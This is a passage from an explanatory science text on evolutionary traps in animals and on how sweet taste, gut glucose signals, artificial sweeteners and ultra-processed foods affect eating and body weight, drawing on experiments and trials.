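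Sawada and colleagues studied hairworms, which grow inside mantids but must breed in water. Infected mantids approach horizontally polarized light, which the worms themselves do not see, and jump into the water. In a greenhouse with four pools that polarized light to different degrees, infected mantids entered the more strongly polarizing pools more often than the one that polarized light by only 2%.

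The asphalt roads near the worms' habitats polarized light by 30% on average, with a range of 16% to 57%. This range overlaps with that of permanent water and does not exceed it, so the cue misleads the mantids without being exaggerated. At the sites in Japan and Taiwan where the researchers could compare mantids on asphalt with those in trees, more than 80% of the mantids on asphalt had worms, compared with fewer than 20% of those in trees. This difference alone does not prove that asphalt attracts infected mantids, because they may simply leave the trees more often. A second greenhouse experiment tested attraction more directly by offering infected mantids one panel of asphalt and three of cement, which polarized light less. The mantids walked on the asphalt most often.

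The researchers found more than 100 dead worms on about 500 meters of road in Osaka in both 2021 and 2022. They do not know what share of all the worms this represents, or whether the population is falling.

### Beer bottles, plastic and warm springs

Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that male giant jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with short brown beer bottles known as stubbies. Females are large, reddish brown and bumpy, and the bottles were larger still, with a similar color and small bumps around the base. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) report in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* that males crowded around the bottles and ignored fertile females nearby. The size of the bottles exaggerated one of the males' cues, but the color also had to be right, since males showed no interest in green bottles of the same kind.

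Plastic in water can resemble food. In *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how three species of fish respond to small pieces of plastic. In one maze, a fish could swim toward plain plastic or plastic soaked in alanine, an amino acid that smells of food. In another, it could swim toward plastic that was brown, like its usual food, or plastic in a mixture of other colors. The researchers tested 20 fish of each species in each maze.

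Largemouth bass spent longer near the brown plastic, and bighead carp spent longer near the plastic that smelled of food. Goldfish unexpectedly stayed longer near the plain plastic than the scented plastic. Across all three species, fish were not significantly more likely to go first to the plastic that resembled food (p = 0.090). A single cue may attract one species and not another. The cues matched those of ordinary food without exceeding them, so they were at most misleading, not supernormal.

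Goldfish and bass also repeatedly took plastic pellets into their mouths and spat them out. Goldfish held the softest pellets longest, perhaps because they were about as soft as wet food. Both species held pellets longer in larger groups, possibly to avoid losing potential food to a competitor. Carp filter their food from the water, and the researchers found plastic on the gills of every carp they scanned. It is unclear whether these fish are in a trap by Robertson and Hutto's standard, because the experiments mainly compared one plastic with another and did not measure survival or breeding.

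A trap can also affect when an animal acts. Lake sturgeon in North America time their spawning by river temperature, river flow and the phase of the moon. Fish that spawn early, in cold water around a new moon, produce large larvae that drift downstream about a month later, on dark nights and among many other small animals. In *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, Riedy, Wassink and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if a warming climate stopped these conditions from coinciding.

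In 64 trials, they released larvae into an artificial stream with two predatory fish for an hour. They varied the temperature at which they had raised the larvae, the amount of light and the number of other prey. Their statistical model gives the following survival rates for large larvae raised in cold water.

| Light | Other prey | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Many | 69% |
| Moonlit | Many | 43% |
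| Dark | Few | 17% |
| Moonlit | Few | 10% |

A parent that followed the usual temperature cue could therefore lose most of its larvae if they drifted at the wrong time. The cue would be misleading but not exaggerated, because the water would be no warmer than sturgeon have spawned in before. The experiment shows how harmful a mismatch could be, but it did not test when adults choose to spawn or show that warming has already produced these conditions in the river.

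### Learning, evolving and changing the cue

An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives its mistake, faces the same choice again and can connect the result with what it did. The fish in Liang and colleagues' tanks met all three conditions. As the tests went on, they caught fewer pellets and held them for less time, which suggests that they were learning. Nobody tested whether they would remember what they had learned among real food. A dragonfly stuck in oil never faces the choice again. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* points out that a frog usually leaves after laying its eggs, so it may never find out that the pond dried up and killed its tadpoles.

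Learning can even lead animals into a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for easy meals of discarded fish, but this food is unsuitable for their chicks. The adult gets a reward each time, and the harm to its chicks appears later. Intelligence is not enough to prevent such traps either, since the same paper counts the human appetite for sugar and fat as one.

Evolution can correct mistakes that animals cannot learn to avoid, because those that choose badly leave fewer descendants. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* reports that red-legged frogs took about 70 years to evolve avoidance of bullfrogs that people had introduced. It also describes a North American butterfly that lays eggs on garlic mustard, an invasive plant on which its caterpillars did poorly. Where garlic mustard became more common than the native plants, the caterpillars came to do better on it, so the butterfly did not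 need to lose its preference for the plant.

People can often end a trap faster by changing the cue. Robertson and Blumstein report that a grid of white lines, which do not polarize light, stops a solar panel from attracting aquatic insects. At a bridge where street lamps drew insects up from the river to lay eggs on the road, lamps near the base of the bridge kept them close to the water. The makers of the Australian beer bottles later removed the bumps, and Robertson and Blumstein say this ended the beetles' trap. They do not give a count of matings before and after the change, so the solar panels are stronger evidence that changing one feature can work.

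When people can't change the cue, they may be able to keep animals away or make the trap less harmful. Some endangered bark beetles lay eggs in piles of cut timber that later go to a sawmill. One study estimated that moving the timber promptly to central stores would raise the beetles' breeding success by 5% to 23%.

### When a trap can end a population

Whether a trap wipes out a population depends on how many animals it catches, how much it harms them and how quickly their preferences can change. In *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012) compared two kinds of trap in a computer model of migratory birds. The birds began with good habitat, where their numbers would grow by 7% a year, and moderate habitat, where they would grow by 2%. In one version, the good habitat deteriorated but still looked good. In the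 other, a new habitat that was just as bad and as large appeared on land the birds had not used before.

Extinction was more likely when the old habitat deteriorated, partly because population growth there could offset less of the decline in the trap. Suppose numbers in the trap fall by 10% a year. If all the good habitat remains and all the birds outside the trap use it, the population can hold steady with up to 41% of its birds in the trap. If only moderate habitat remains, the limit is 17%.

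The birds in the model could also evolve. Fletcher and colleagues used the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, g_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta g_i)}{\bar w}$$

- g<sub>i</sub> is bird i's inherited preference for the better habitat, from 0 to 1.
- w<sub>i</sub> is its fitness, here the number of birds it contributes to the next year, counting itself if it survives.
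- Bars mark averages over the population, and E is also an average.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive when birds with a stronger preference for the better habitat have higher fitness.
- Δg<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the preference of a parent and that of its offspring.

Suppose 80 of 100 birds always choose the trap and contribute 0.8 birds each to the next year, while 20 always choose good habitat and contribute 1.05 each. Offspring inherit their parents' preference exactly, so the second term is zero. Dividing the covariance, 0.04, by the average fitness, 0.85, gives a rise of about 0.047 in the share of birds that choose good habitat, from 20% to nearly 25%. The population falls from 100 to 85. The table follows this population further and compares it with one that starts with only two birds choosing good habitat.

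| Year | Population if 20 birds start with the better preference | Population if 2 do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 52 | 35 |
| 11 | 41 | 12 |
| 20 | 54 | 6 |
| 33 | 100 | 10 |

Both populations would eventually recover if chance played no part, but a storm or a bad breeding season could easily kill the last six birds. Evolution has to replace the harmful preference before a population becomes that small. Battin's 2004 review, *When good animals love bad habitats*, reported that in theory a trap would drive a local population to extinction under most circumstances. Fletcher and colleagues found that populations could survive under more conditions when their preferences could evolve, which may help explain why many species persist in landscapes that people have drastically altered.

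A shrinking population may also become more vulnerable to a severe trap. When animals are numerous, competition forces some of them into the better habitat they like less, but when few remain, all of them can settle in the trap. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modeled populations spread across many connected patches and found that traps did the most damage when they made up a large share of the habitat, strongly attracted animals and greatly reduced their fitness.

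Field evidence on attractiveness is less clear. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing combined results from 27 papers and concluded that severe traps, in which animals prefer the poor option, reduce fitness more than equal-preference traps. The average effect was larger in severe traps, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the data support the conclusion only weakly. They found a clearer difference between the ways traps form, with the greatest losses where a poor option had become more attractive without changing in quality.

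Wildlife managers have deliberately used attractive cues as traps to remove the last members of a population. Hunters had killed about 99% of the more than 230,000 feral goats on three Galápagos islands, but the survivors were hard to find. Managers released females with radio collars, followed them to other goats, and shot the goats they found. They then gave some of the females hormones that kept them in heat, which drew out the remaining males, and eventually no feral goats were left.

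Evidence that accidental traps cause extinction is scarce. Robertson and Blumstein cite the loss of one population of Edith's checkerspot, a North American butterfly, and of one of the last two populations of the Negev lizard. They found that about half of the species known to be in traps are threatened with extinction, a higher share than among birds, mammals, amphibians or the reptiles they compared. The traps may have contributed to the threat, or biologists may have found more traps among rare species because they study those species more closely.

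## Sweet taste without calories

A mouse that drinks an artificial sweetener later gets a signal that it was not sugar, because its gut responds to sugar separately from its tongue, whereas a mayfly that mistakes asphalt for water and lays its eggs there gets no such signal.

Sucralose, a common sweetener, is table sugar (sucrose) with some of its chemical groups replaced by chlorine, and it provides no calories. Sugar and sweeteners activate the same sweet receptor on the tongue's taste cells, which is made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. In *Short-Term Consumption of Sucralose with, but Not without, Carbohydrate*, Dalenberg, Patel and colleagues (2020) matched the sweetness of a drink containing 30.38 grams of sucrose with only 0.06 grams of sucralose, about a five-hundredth as much.

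The difference appears in the small intestine. Sucrose splits into glucose and fructose there, and a protein called SGLT1 carries the glucose into cells in the intestinal wall. Some of these cells, called neuropod cells, connect to the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022), Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues put sugars and sweeteners directly into the intestines of anesthetized mice and recorded from the nerve. The nerve fired more within seconds of sucrose or glucose entering the intestine, but it also fired more after sucralose, acesulfame K and saccharin.

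The gut therefore detects sweeteners but signals them differently from sugar. Sucrose made the neuropod cells release the chemical messenger glutamate, while sucralose acted on the T1R3 protein and made them release a different messenger, ATP. Of 54 vagal neurons, 22 responded only to sucrose, 12 only to sucralose and none to both. Blocking SGLT1 abolished the vagus nerve's response to sucrose but not to sucralose.

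Ripe fruit provides sweetness and glucose together, so an animal's liking for fruit can't show which of the two it has learned to seek. Researchers can separate them by giving an animal a calorie-free sweetener, or by giving sugar to an animal that cannot taste it.

### Mice that learn to prefer sugar they cannot taste

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, used mice that lacked a protein needed for sensing sweetness. According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, the mice came to prefer sugar water to plain water within about ten minutes. Normal mice also preferred sucralose to water, but the sweet-blind mice never did. Drinking sucrose raised dopamine in the sweet-blind animals' ventral striatum, a part of the brain's reward system that usually responds to tasty food.

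*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a later experiment in which sweet-blind mice received sucrose on one side of the cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two comparison groups later favored the sucrose side 70% and 79% of the time. Mice that had lost a group of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control appetite, showed no preference (50%), though their difference from one of the comparison groups fell short of the usual 5% threshold for significance.

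In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) traced the signal from the gut into the brain. They gave nine normal mice bottles of glucose and acesulfame K solution, at strengths that mice new to both found about equally attractive. Within 48 hours the mice were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice without working sweet receptors made the same switch.

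Glucose in the gut activated a group of cells in the brainstem, and cutting the vagus nerve eliminated this response. Tan and colleagues then used a toxin to silence those cells in six mice. The mice still chose either glucose or the sweetener acesulfame K over water, so they were still attracted to sweetness. But they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener.

Another experiment created a preference artificially. Eight mice could choose between cherry and grape drinks, one much sweeter than the other, and the less sweet one made up only 18% of what they drank. The researchers had altered the same brainstem cells in these mice so that a drug would activate them. When they added the drug to the less sweet drink, its share rose to 61%. In mice without the alteration, the drug made almost no difference (19% before and 21% after).

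Buchanan and colleagues showed that the gut signal also matters from moment to moment. They threaded a flexible optical fiber into the intestines of mice that already preferred sucrose to sucralose, and used light to silence the neuropod cells. During a one-hour test, these mice took 59% of their drink from the sucrose bottle, compared with 91% for littermates whose cells did not respond to the light. The preference returned in later tests without the light, so the mice had been unable to tell the drinks apart, rather than forgetting which one they preferred.

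The vagus nerve may not be the only route. The review *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavors paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve's branches below the diaphragm.

How much the pathway influences human choices is also uncertain. In Buchanan and colleagues' study, sugar made intestinal tissue grown from one human donor release glutamate, while sucralose did not. Charles Zuker, the senior researcher on Tan's study, believes people have essentially the same pathway, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. But the review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent experiments do not show that the pathway determines what children choose to eat.

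### A second proxy that checks the first

De Araujo and colleagues concluded that their mice had learned to prefer sucrose for its calories. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the preference depends on the glucose molecule instead. Their mice also came to prefer MDG, a modified form of glucose that SGLT1 transports but the body cannot use for energy. Fructose has calories, but SGLT1 does not transport it, and the mice developed no preference for it.

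| Substance | Sweet taste | Glucose signal from the gut | Usable calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sucralose | Yes | No | No |
| Fructose | Yes | No | Yes |
| MDG | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maltodextrin, a starch-like carbohydrate | No | Yes | Yes |

The gut signal is therefore a proxy too. It indicates that glucose has arrived where the body can absorb it, which in nature almost always means energy has arrived as well. Two proxies together wrongly accept fewer foods than one does. If each wrongly accepted a tenth of sugarless foods, and their errors were unrelated, only one in a hundred would pass both.

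An evolved reward function can thus include a partial check on its proxy. Sweetness attracts the mouse at once, and the gut signal then determines whether its preference for the drink grows stronger. The earlier example of a forager that could taste only sweetness left out this correction.

The check for glucose gives sugar an advantage over sweeteners, but mice still choose the sweetener acesulfame K over water. It also detects only whether glucose has arrived, not whether the animal needs more. A sugary soft drink tastes sweet and delivers glucose, so the check offers no protection against consuming too much sugar.

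### Can sweeteners teach the body to distrust sweetness?

The body also uses taste to prepare for food it has not yet absorbed. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* reports that, in mice, certain brainstem cells that help restrain eating respond about as strongly when the animals lick sucralose as when they lick glucose. Sucralose delivered straight to the stomach does not produce this response.

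If sweetness helps the body anticipate calories, calorie-free sweeteners might make sweetness a less reliable guide. Suppose every sweet drink a person has ever had contained 120 calories. A body that had learned this would prepare for 120 calories at the first sip. If half of those drinks were then replaced with sugar-free ones, a sweet drink would contain 60 calories on average. A body that learned the new average would prepare too little for a sugary drink and might regulate later eating less well.

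Swithers and Davidson, in *A Role for Sweet Taste* (2008), tested this idea by adding yogurt to the diet of rats. Some rats got yogurt sweetened with glucose, and others got yogurt sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. The saccharin group gained more weight. The groups were small, with nine rats on saccharin and eight on glucose, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Saccharin may lead to weight gain*.

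Boakes, Kendig and colleagues (2016) modeled two experiments on this one but got a different result, stated in their title, *Sweetening yoghurt with glucose, but not with saccharin, promotes weight gain*. Their first experiment also included rats that ate unsweetened yogurt. Without that group, a difference between the saccharin and glucose groups could not show whether saccharin increased weight gain or glucose reduced it.

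Other rat studies have had mixed results. The review *Does low-energy sweetener consumption affect energy intake and body weight?* found no significant effect on weight in 16 studies that offered rats saccharin solution alongside water for two to three weeks, although the rats took in about 40 times the acceptable daily intake for people. Adding saccharin to wet mash increased weight gain in four out of five studies at one concentration, but the rats also ate more mash, and adding sugar or fat had similar effects. The simplest explanation is that the mash tasted better, which does not require the rats to have learned anything about calories.

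One longer experiment supports Swithers and Davidson. *Long-term intake of saccharin decreases post-absortive energy expenditure at rest* reports a 17-week experiment in which 12 rats ate yogurt sweetened with saccharin and 10 ate yogurt sweetened with sucrose. The saccharin group gained an average of 146 grams and the sucrose group 106 grams, even though the sucrose group got 2.8 times as many calories from its yogurt. Better taste cannot easily explain this, since both yogurts were sweet. The difference became significant only in the 16th week, so shorter experiments could have missed it. Saccharin may therefore increase weight gain in rats under some conditions, but the failure to replicate the original result leaves the proposed mechanism in doubt.

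### Sucralose with carbohydrate

Dalenberg and colleagues tested the idea in people. They randomly assigned 45 healthy adults who didn't regularly use sweeteners to one of three drinks. One contained sucralose and no calories, another sucrose and 120 calories, and the third sucralose plus enough maltodextrin to provide 120 calories. Participants had seven of their assigned drinks over two weeks. Before and after this period, most of them drank a glucose solution while researchers measured their blood sugar and insulin.

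The calorie-free sucralose drink had no detectable effect, though it is the only one that should have caused trouble if separating sweetness from calories does harm. Early insulin response rose by 37 to 40 percentage points more in the group that drank sucralose with maltodextrin than in the other two groups. That group's blood sugar response did not differ, so their bodies seemed to need more insulin to handle the same amount of glucose. A further group that drank maltodextrin alone showed no change.

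The researchers also began a parallel study of adolescents but stopped it after a measure of insulin resistance rose sharply in two of the three participants drinking the combination. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, though the pattern matches the adult result.

Dalenberg and colleagues say their findings refute the theory that sweeteners do harm by separating sweetness from calories. The theory does not predict the harm they found, because the combination drink was both sweet and caloric. But seven sucralose drinks over two weeks are too few to refute the theory. Someone who ate ten sugary things a day would have eaten 140 in that time, so the sucralose drinks would have made up less than 5% of their sweet experiences. Months of heavy use might have a different effect.

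They suggest instead that sucralose changes how the body processes glucose that arrives at the same time. A mechanism in the gut has some support. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* reports that artificial sweeteners increase the amount of SGLT1 in the intestines of mice, which could affect how the mice absorb sugar.

Results in humans are less consistent. According to the review *Metabolic Effects of Selected Conventional and Alternative Sweeteners*, the great majority of studies found that sucralose alone did not affect blood sugar or insulin in healthy people. In one study, drinking sucralose before a glucose test lowered blood sugar. In another, people who took sucralose in capsules for four weeks became less sensitive to insulin than people who took empty capsules. Capsules largely bypass the tongue, so that effect probably did not come from learning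 that sweetness doesn't reliably predict calories.

### Sucralose and hunger

A brain-imaging trial prompted concern that sucralose makes people hungry. In *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025) studied 75 adults aged 18 to 35, of whom 28 had a healthy weight, 24 were overweight and 23 had obesity. On separate mornings after an overnight fast, each participant had water, a drink with 75 grams of sucrose and an equally sweet drink with sucralose. The researchers measured blood flow in the hypothalamus before the drink and 10 and 35 minutes afterward, and asked about hunger for up to two hours.

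Blood flow in the outer part of the hypothalamus was higher after sucralose than after either sucrose or water. Participants were also hungrier after sucralose than after sucrose, but no hungrier than after water (p = 0.99). The sucrose drink contained about 300 calories, so it most likely satisfied some hunger that the sucralose did not.

Chakravartti and colleagues had expected sucralose to increase hunger more than water. They suggest that it might still increase cravings over time, which their study did not test. Greater blood flow in the hypothalamus has accompanied hunger in other research, but here it rose after sucralose, compared with water, without a matching rise in reported hunger. The participants' ratings are more direct evidence of how hungry they felt than blood flow is.

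The contrast also disappears with a smaller dose of sugar. *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners* (2026) reports on 30 healthy people who drank water, water with 25 grams of sucrose, and equally sweet waters with sucralose, stevia and other sweeteners. Blood flow in the hypothalamus did not differ significantly between the drinks, and changes in appetite were similar. Stevia did alter activity in brain regions associated with reward, so not all the sweeteners affected the brain as sugar did.

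Neither study can show whether people who use sweeteners eventually gain weight. Someone may be hungrier an hour after a diet drink and still eat fewer calories over the whole day.

### Trials and cohort studies of body weight

The SWEET trial, which European researchers published in 2025, followed adults for a year. They first lost weight on a low-calorie diet and then tried to keep it off, while one group consumed sweeteners and the other avoided them. Both groups could eat some added sugar. The review *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* gives the average change in weight from the start of the trial.

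| Time | Sweeteners included | Sweeteners avoided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −9.1 kg | −7.5 kg | 1.6 kg |
| 12 months | −7.2 kg | −5.6 kg | 1.6 kg |

The sweetener group did better at both times. Its advantage stayed the same during the second half of the year, when both groups regained 1.9 kilograms on average. If sweeteners gradually ruined the body's ability to regulate eating, the sweetener group should have regained more. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The review reports a difference of 1.6 ± 0.7 kilograms at one year, and if 0.7 is the standard error, the plausible range is about 0.2 to 3 kilograms.

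*Effects of the Daily Consumption of Stevia on Glucose Homeostasis, Body Weight* reports a shorter trial with similar results. Healthy adults who took stevia drops before lunch and dinner kept their weight steady for 12 weeks, while a control group gained weight. Everyone knew who was taking stevia, which may have affected how they ate. Chakravartti and colleagues summarize earlier randomized trials as showing that sweeteners had neutral or beneficial effects on weight.

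Cohort studies, which follow people for years and record what they eat without assigning them a diet, give a less favorable picture. Several have linked sweeteners to later weight gain, obesity and diabetes. But people often start using sweeteners because they are already gaining weight, and this reverse causation makes the links hard to interpret.

Suppose that sweeteners have no effect, and that 200 out of 1,000 people are already gaining weight. Over the next few years, these 200 will gain another 5 kilograms each, and the other 800 will gain 1 kilogram each. Worry about weight leads 60% of the 200 to choose diet drinks, compared with 20% of the 800.

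| | Already gaining weight | Others | Average later gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use diet drinks | 120 | 160 | 2.7 kg |
| Do not | 80 | 640 | 1.4 kg |

The diet drinkers gained nearly twice as much weight as the others, even though the drinks had no effect on their weight. If the drinks had prevented 0.7 kilograms of gain in each user, the users would still have gained 2.0 kilograms, more than the others. Researchers can compare people with the same starting weight, but those people may already be gaining weight at different rates.

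Random assignment avoids this problem because it gives each group a similar mix of people. Trials are therefore better evidence about weight, but they are much weaker evidence about heart disease or diabetes. These diseases can take decades to develop, so a one-year trial would rarely detect them. Cohort studies can follow people for that long, but some participants may have given up sugar because of an early illness or a doctor's warning.

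In a guideline published in 2023, before the SWEET results, the World Health Organization advised against using non-sugar sweeteners to control weight or reduce the risk of chronic disease. Its review of randomized trials found that people who used sweeteners ended up about 0.7 kilograms lighter on average, but most of the trials were short. The cohort studies linked long-term use to higher risks of type 2 diabetes, cardiovascular disease and death. The organization saw no good evidence of a lasting benefit and some sign of possible harm, so it advised people to make their diet less sweet instead.

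The recommendation is conditional, meaning the organization was not certain that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, partly because reverse causation might explain the cohort results. The recommendation also does not apply to people who already have diabetes. The SWEET trial weakens the argument that any weight benefit is brief, at least for people who have just lost weight by dieting. It does not settle whether decades of use cause disease.

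### When fooling the tongue helps

A sweetener's effect depends largely on what it replaces. Replacing a 120-calorie soft drink with a diet version initially saves 120 calories. Hunger may lead people to eat some of those calories back later, but the trial results suggest that they do not usually eat back all of them. Switching from water to a diet drink saves no calories. Adding sucralose to a high-carbohydrate meal may even do some harm, if Dalenberg and colleagues' result holds up in larger studies.

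Sucralose helps dieters because it tastes sweet but the rest of the body does not treat it as sugar. This may also be why sweeteners have not replaced sugar. Tan and colleagues say that more than four decades of sweeteners in consumer products have had a negligible effect on how much people consume and crave sugar, and they attribute this to the absence of the gut signal that sugar produces.

They propose a new kind of sweetener that would activate both the tongue's receptor and the gut pathway. In mice, MDG comes close to doing this. Such a sweetener might remove one reason to return to sugar, but it might not satisfy hunger. In Chakravartti and colleagues' trial, larger rises in blood glucose after sucrose accompanied larger falls in blood flow in the inner part of the hypothalamus, and people with larger falls reported less hunger. The new sweetener would probably leave this later signal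 unchanged if the body could not use it as glucose.

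## Energy-dense and ultra-processed food

The taste of a chocolate bar accurately signals that it contains plenty of energy, unlike the sweetness of a diet drink, which contains almost none. Yet people often eat more chocolate, pizza and chips than they need. Much of the research on this overeating concerns ultra-processed food. In the Nova system, which classifies foods by how they are processed, the term refers to industrial products made largely from extracts of other foods, usually with additives. Examples include soft drinks, packaged cookies, chicken nuggets and many breakfast cereals.

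According to the reward hypothesis, such foods are supernormal stimuli because they combine sugar, fat and salt in amounts that make them more rewarding than natural foods, so people keep eating after they have had enough. According to the satiety hypothesis, the foods are about as rewarding as a good home-cooked meal but provide less of what normally makes people stop eating, such as a stretched stomach and time spent chewing. The body uses these signals as proxies for energy, but a pound of pizza fills the stomach about as much as a pound of vegetable stew and may contain more than twice the calories.

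Overeating would be a case of mismatch under either hypothesis. The reward hypothesis attributes it to an exaggerated cue, and the satiety hypothesis to a distribution shift in which the weight of a meal became a less reliable indicator of its energy.

| | Reward hypothesis | Satiety hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Liking and wanting | People like the food more than ordinary food, or want it more | People like and want it about as much |
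| Speed of eating | Fast, because people are eager | Fast, because the food is soft |
| Energy density (calories per gram) | Matters if it makes food more rewarding | Matters even when people like the food no better |
| Brain response | Larger reward response than to ordinary food | Ordinary reward response, with weak or late signals of fullness |

Both hypotheses predict fast eating, and both could be partly true, so the most useful experiments change one property of the food without changing how much people like it.

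### Fat and carbohydrate together

The best evidence for the reward hypothesis comes from a 2018 study by Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, in which people in a brain scanner took part in an auction for snacks. They bid more money for snacks containing both fat and carbohydrate than for snacks with mainly one of them, even though the snacks had equal calories and people found them equally familiar and liked them equally. Someone might, for example, bid $1.00 for a fatty snack and $1.20 for a starchy one. If only the amounts of fat and carbohydrate mattered, that person should bid about $1.10 for an equal mixture with the same calories. In the study, bids for mixtures were higher than this kind of averaging predicts. The mixtures also produced stronger responses in brain areas involved in reward, including part of the striatum.

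Since the participants liked the snacks equally, the bids suggest greater wanting. A questionnaire that measures only how pleasant people find a food could miss this difference.

Rats show a similar effect in how much they eat. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, rats that already had plenty of food ate about as much of a fat and carbohydrate mixture as they did of potato chips. Neither ingredient alone had the same effect. This may be because the gut signals fat and sugar to the brain through separate pathways, and in animals the two together raise dopamine more than either alone.

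Foods high in both fat and sugar are rare in nature, as Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*. Fruits and roots store energy mainly as sugar or starch, many seeds store it as oil, and animals store most of theirs as fat. Some nuts are exceptions, such as cashews, which contain a fair amount of starch as well as plenty of fat. A more important exception is human milk, which gets roughly half its calories from fat and most of the rest from the sugar lactose. Human ancestors therefore began life on the combination, but adults would seldom have found it before people kept dairy animals.

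The combination of fat and carbohydrate may not explain obesity in a simple way. Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the extra reward in people of healthy weight but not in people with overweight or obesity. Either the effect does not drive long-term weight gain, or it weakens in people who have gained weight. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it compared different people at one time.

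Intense sweetness also predates industrial food. Honey is about 80% sugar by weight, compared with about 11% for a typical cola. The Hadza, who forage in northern Tanzania, rank honey as their favorite food, and Frank Marlowe and colleagues reported in 2014 that it supplied a substantial share of their calories. Present-day foragers are an imperfect guide to ancestral diets, partly because the Hadza open bees' nests with metal axes. But because honey is so sweet, it is hard to argue that candy overwhelms people by being sweeter than anything their ancestors tasted. The effort needed to get sugar has changed more clearly. A Hadza man may have to find a nest, climb a tree and put up with stings, while a shopper can buy the same amount of sugar for less than a dollar.

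### Four weeks in a hospital ward

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomized trial of ultra-processed food. Twenty adults lived at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. Researchers offered them about twice the calories they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The two sets of meals had similar amounts of sugar, fat, fiber and salt.

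Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one. The difference in intake shrank slightly over time, to 459 calories a day in the second week.

Participants rated the ultra-processed meals only 4.8 points more pleasant on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratings therefore give the reward hypothesis little support, though with so few people a true difference of around 10 points remains possible. As the satiety hypothesis predicts, participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by 7.4 grams a minute, and reported similar hunger and fullness on both diets despite the extra calories.

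The food in the ultra-processed meals was also more energy-dense. Without drinks, those meals had 1.96 calories per gram, about 85% more than the 1.06 in the unprocessed meals. With drinks, both sets of meals had about 1.03 calories per gram, but only because the ultra-processed meals came with drinks containing dissolved fiber, and drinks do little to make people feel full.

If people had eaten the same weight of solid food, they would have taken in about 85% more calories from it. Their total intake rose by only about 20%, so they must have partly adjusted for the richer food. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, a reanalysis of the same meals, also argues that people are sensitive to calories in energy-rich meals. The signals that end a meal may therefore be weak rather than absent.

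Another possible explanation is the protein leverage hypothesis, which is that people tend to eat until they have had a certain amount of protein. Participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, although it made up 15.6% of the calories offered on the unprocessed diet and 14% on the ultra-processed one. To get 390 calories of protein, someone would need to eat 2,500 calories of the first diet or about 2,790 of the second. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the excess calories. They also point out that participants could have chosen higher-protein foods instead of eating more of everything.

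*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* focuses on why people in the trial ate so little of the unprocessed food. It proposes that a "nutritional intelligence" helps people choose among whole foods. If so, part of the difference between the diets comes from a benefit of unprocessed food, and the ultra-processed meals need not have been unusually rewarding.

### Separating energy density, palatability and speed

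Hall's group then designed a trial to test energy density and palatability separately. It compared four week-long diets, one minimally processed and three ultra-processed. The researchers called a food hyperpalatable if it was high in fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* contrasts this recipe-based definition with asking people what they like, and the two can give different results.

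Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented results from the first 18 participants. The figures for density leave out drinks.

| Diet | Calories from hyperpalatable foods | Calories per gram | Approximate intake above the minimally processed diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 55% | 1.01 | 170 calories a day |
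| Ultra-processed, energy-dense only | 56% | 1.90 | 800 calories a day |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 74% | 1.95 | 1,000 calories a day |

The last column shows the differences Hall presented (170, 630 and 200 calories) as successive steps, because they then add up to the total of 1,000. Nestle (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, instead took 630 as the gap between the diet high in both factors and the diet low in both. That would make the gap between the diet low in both and the minimally processed diet 370 calories, rather than 170.

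The step from low to high energy density had by far the largest of the three effects, and the only statistically significant one. People did not rate any diet significantly more pleasant than another. Hall told Liebman, of the magazine *Nutrition Action*, that additives did not seem very important, because the ultra-processed diet low in both factors contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers but did not lead people to overeat.

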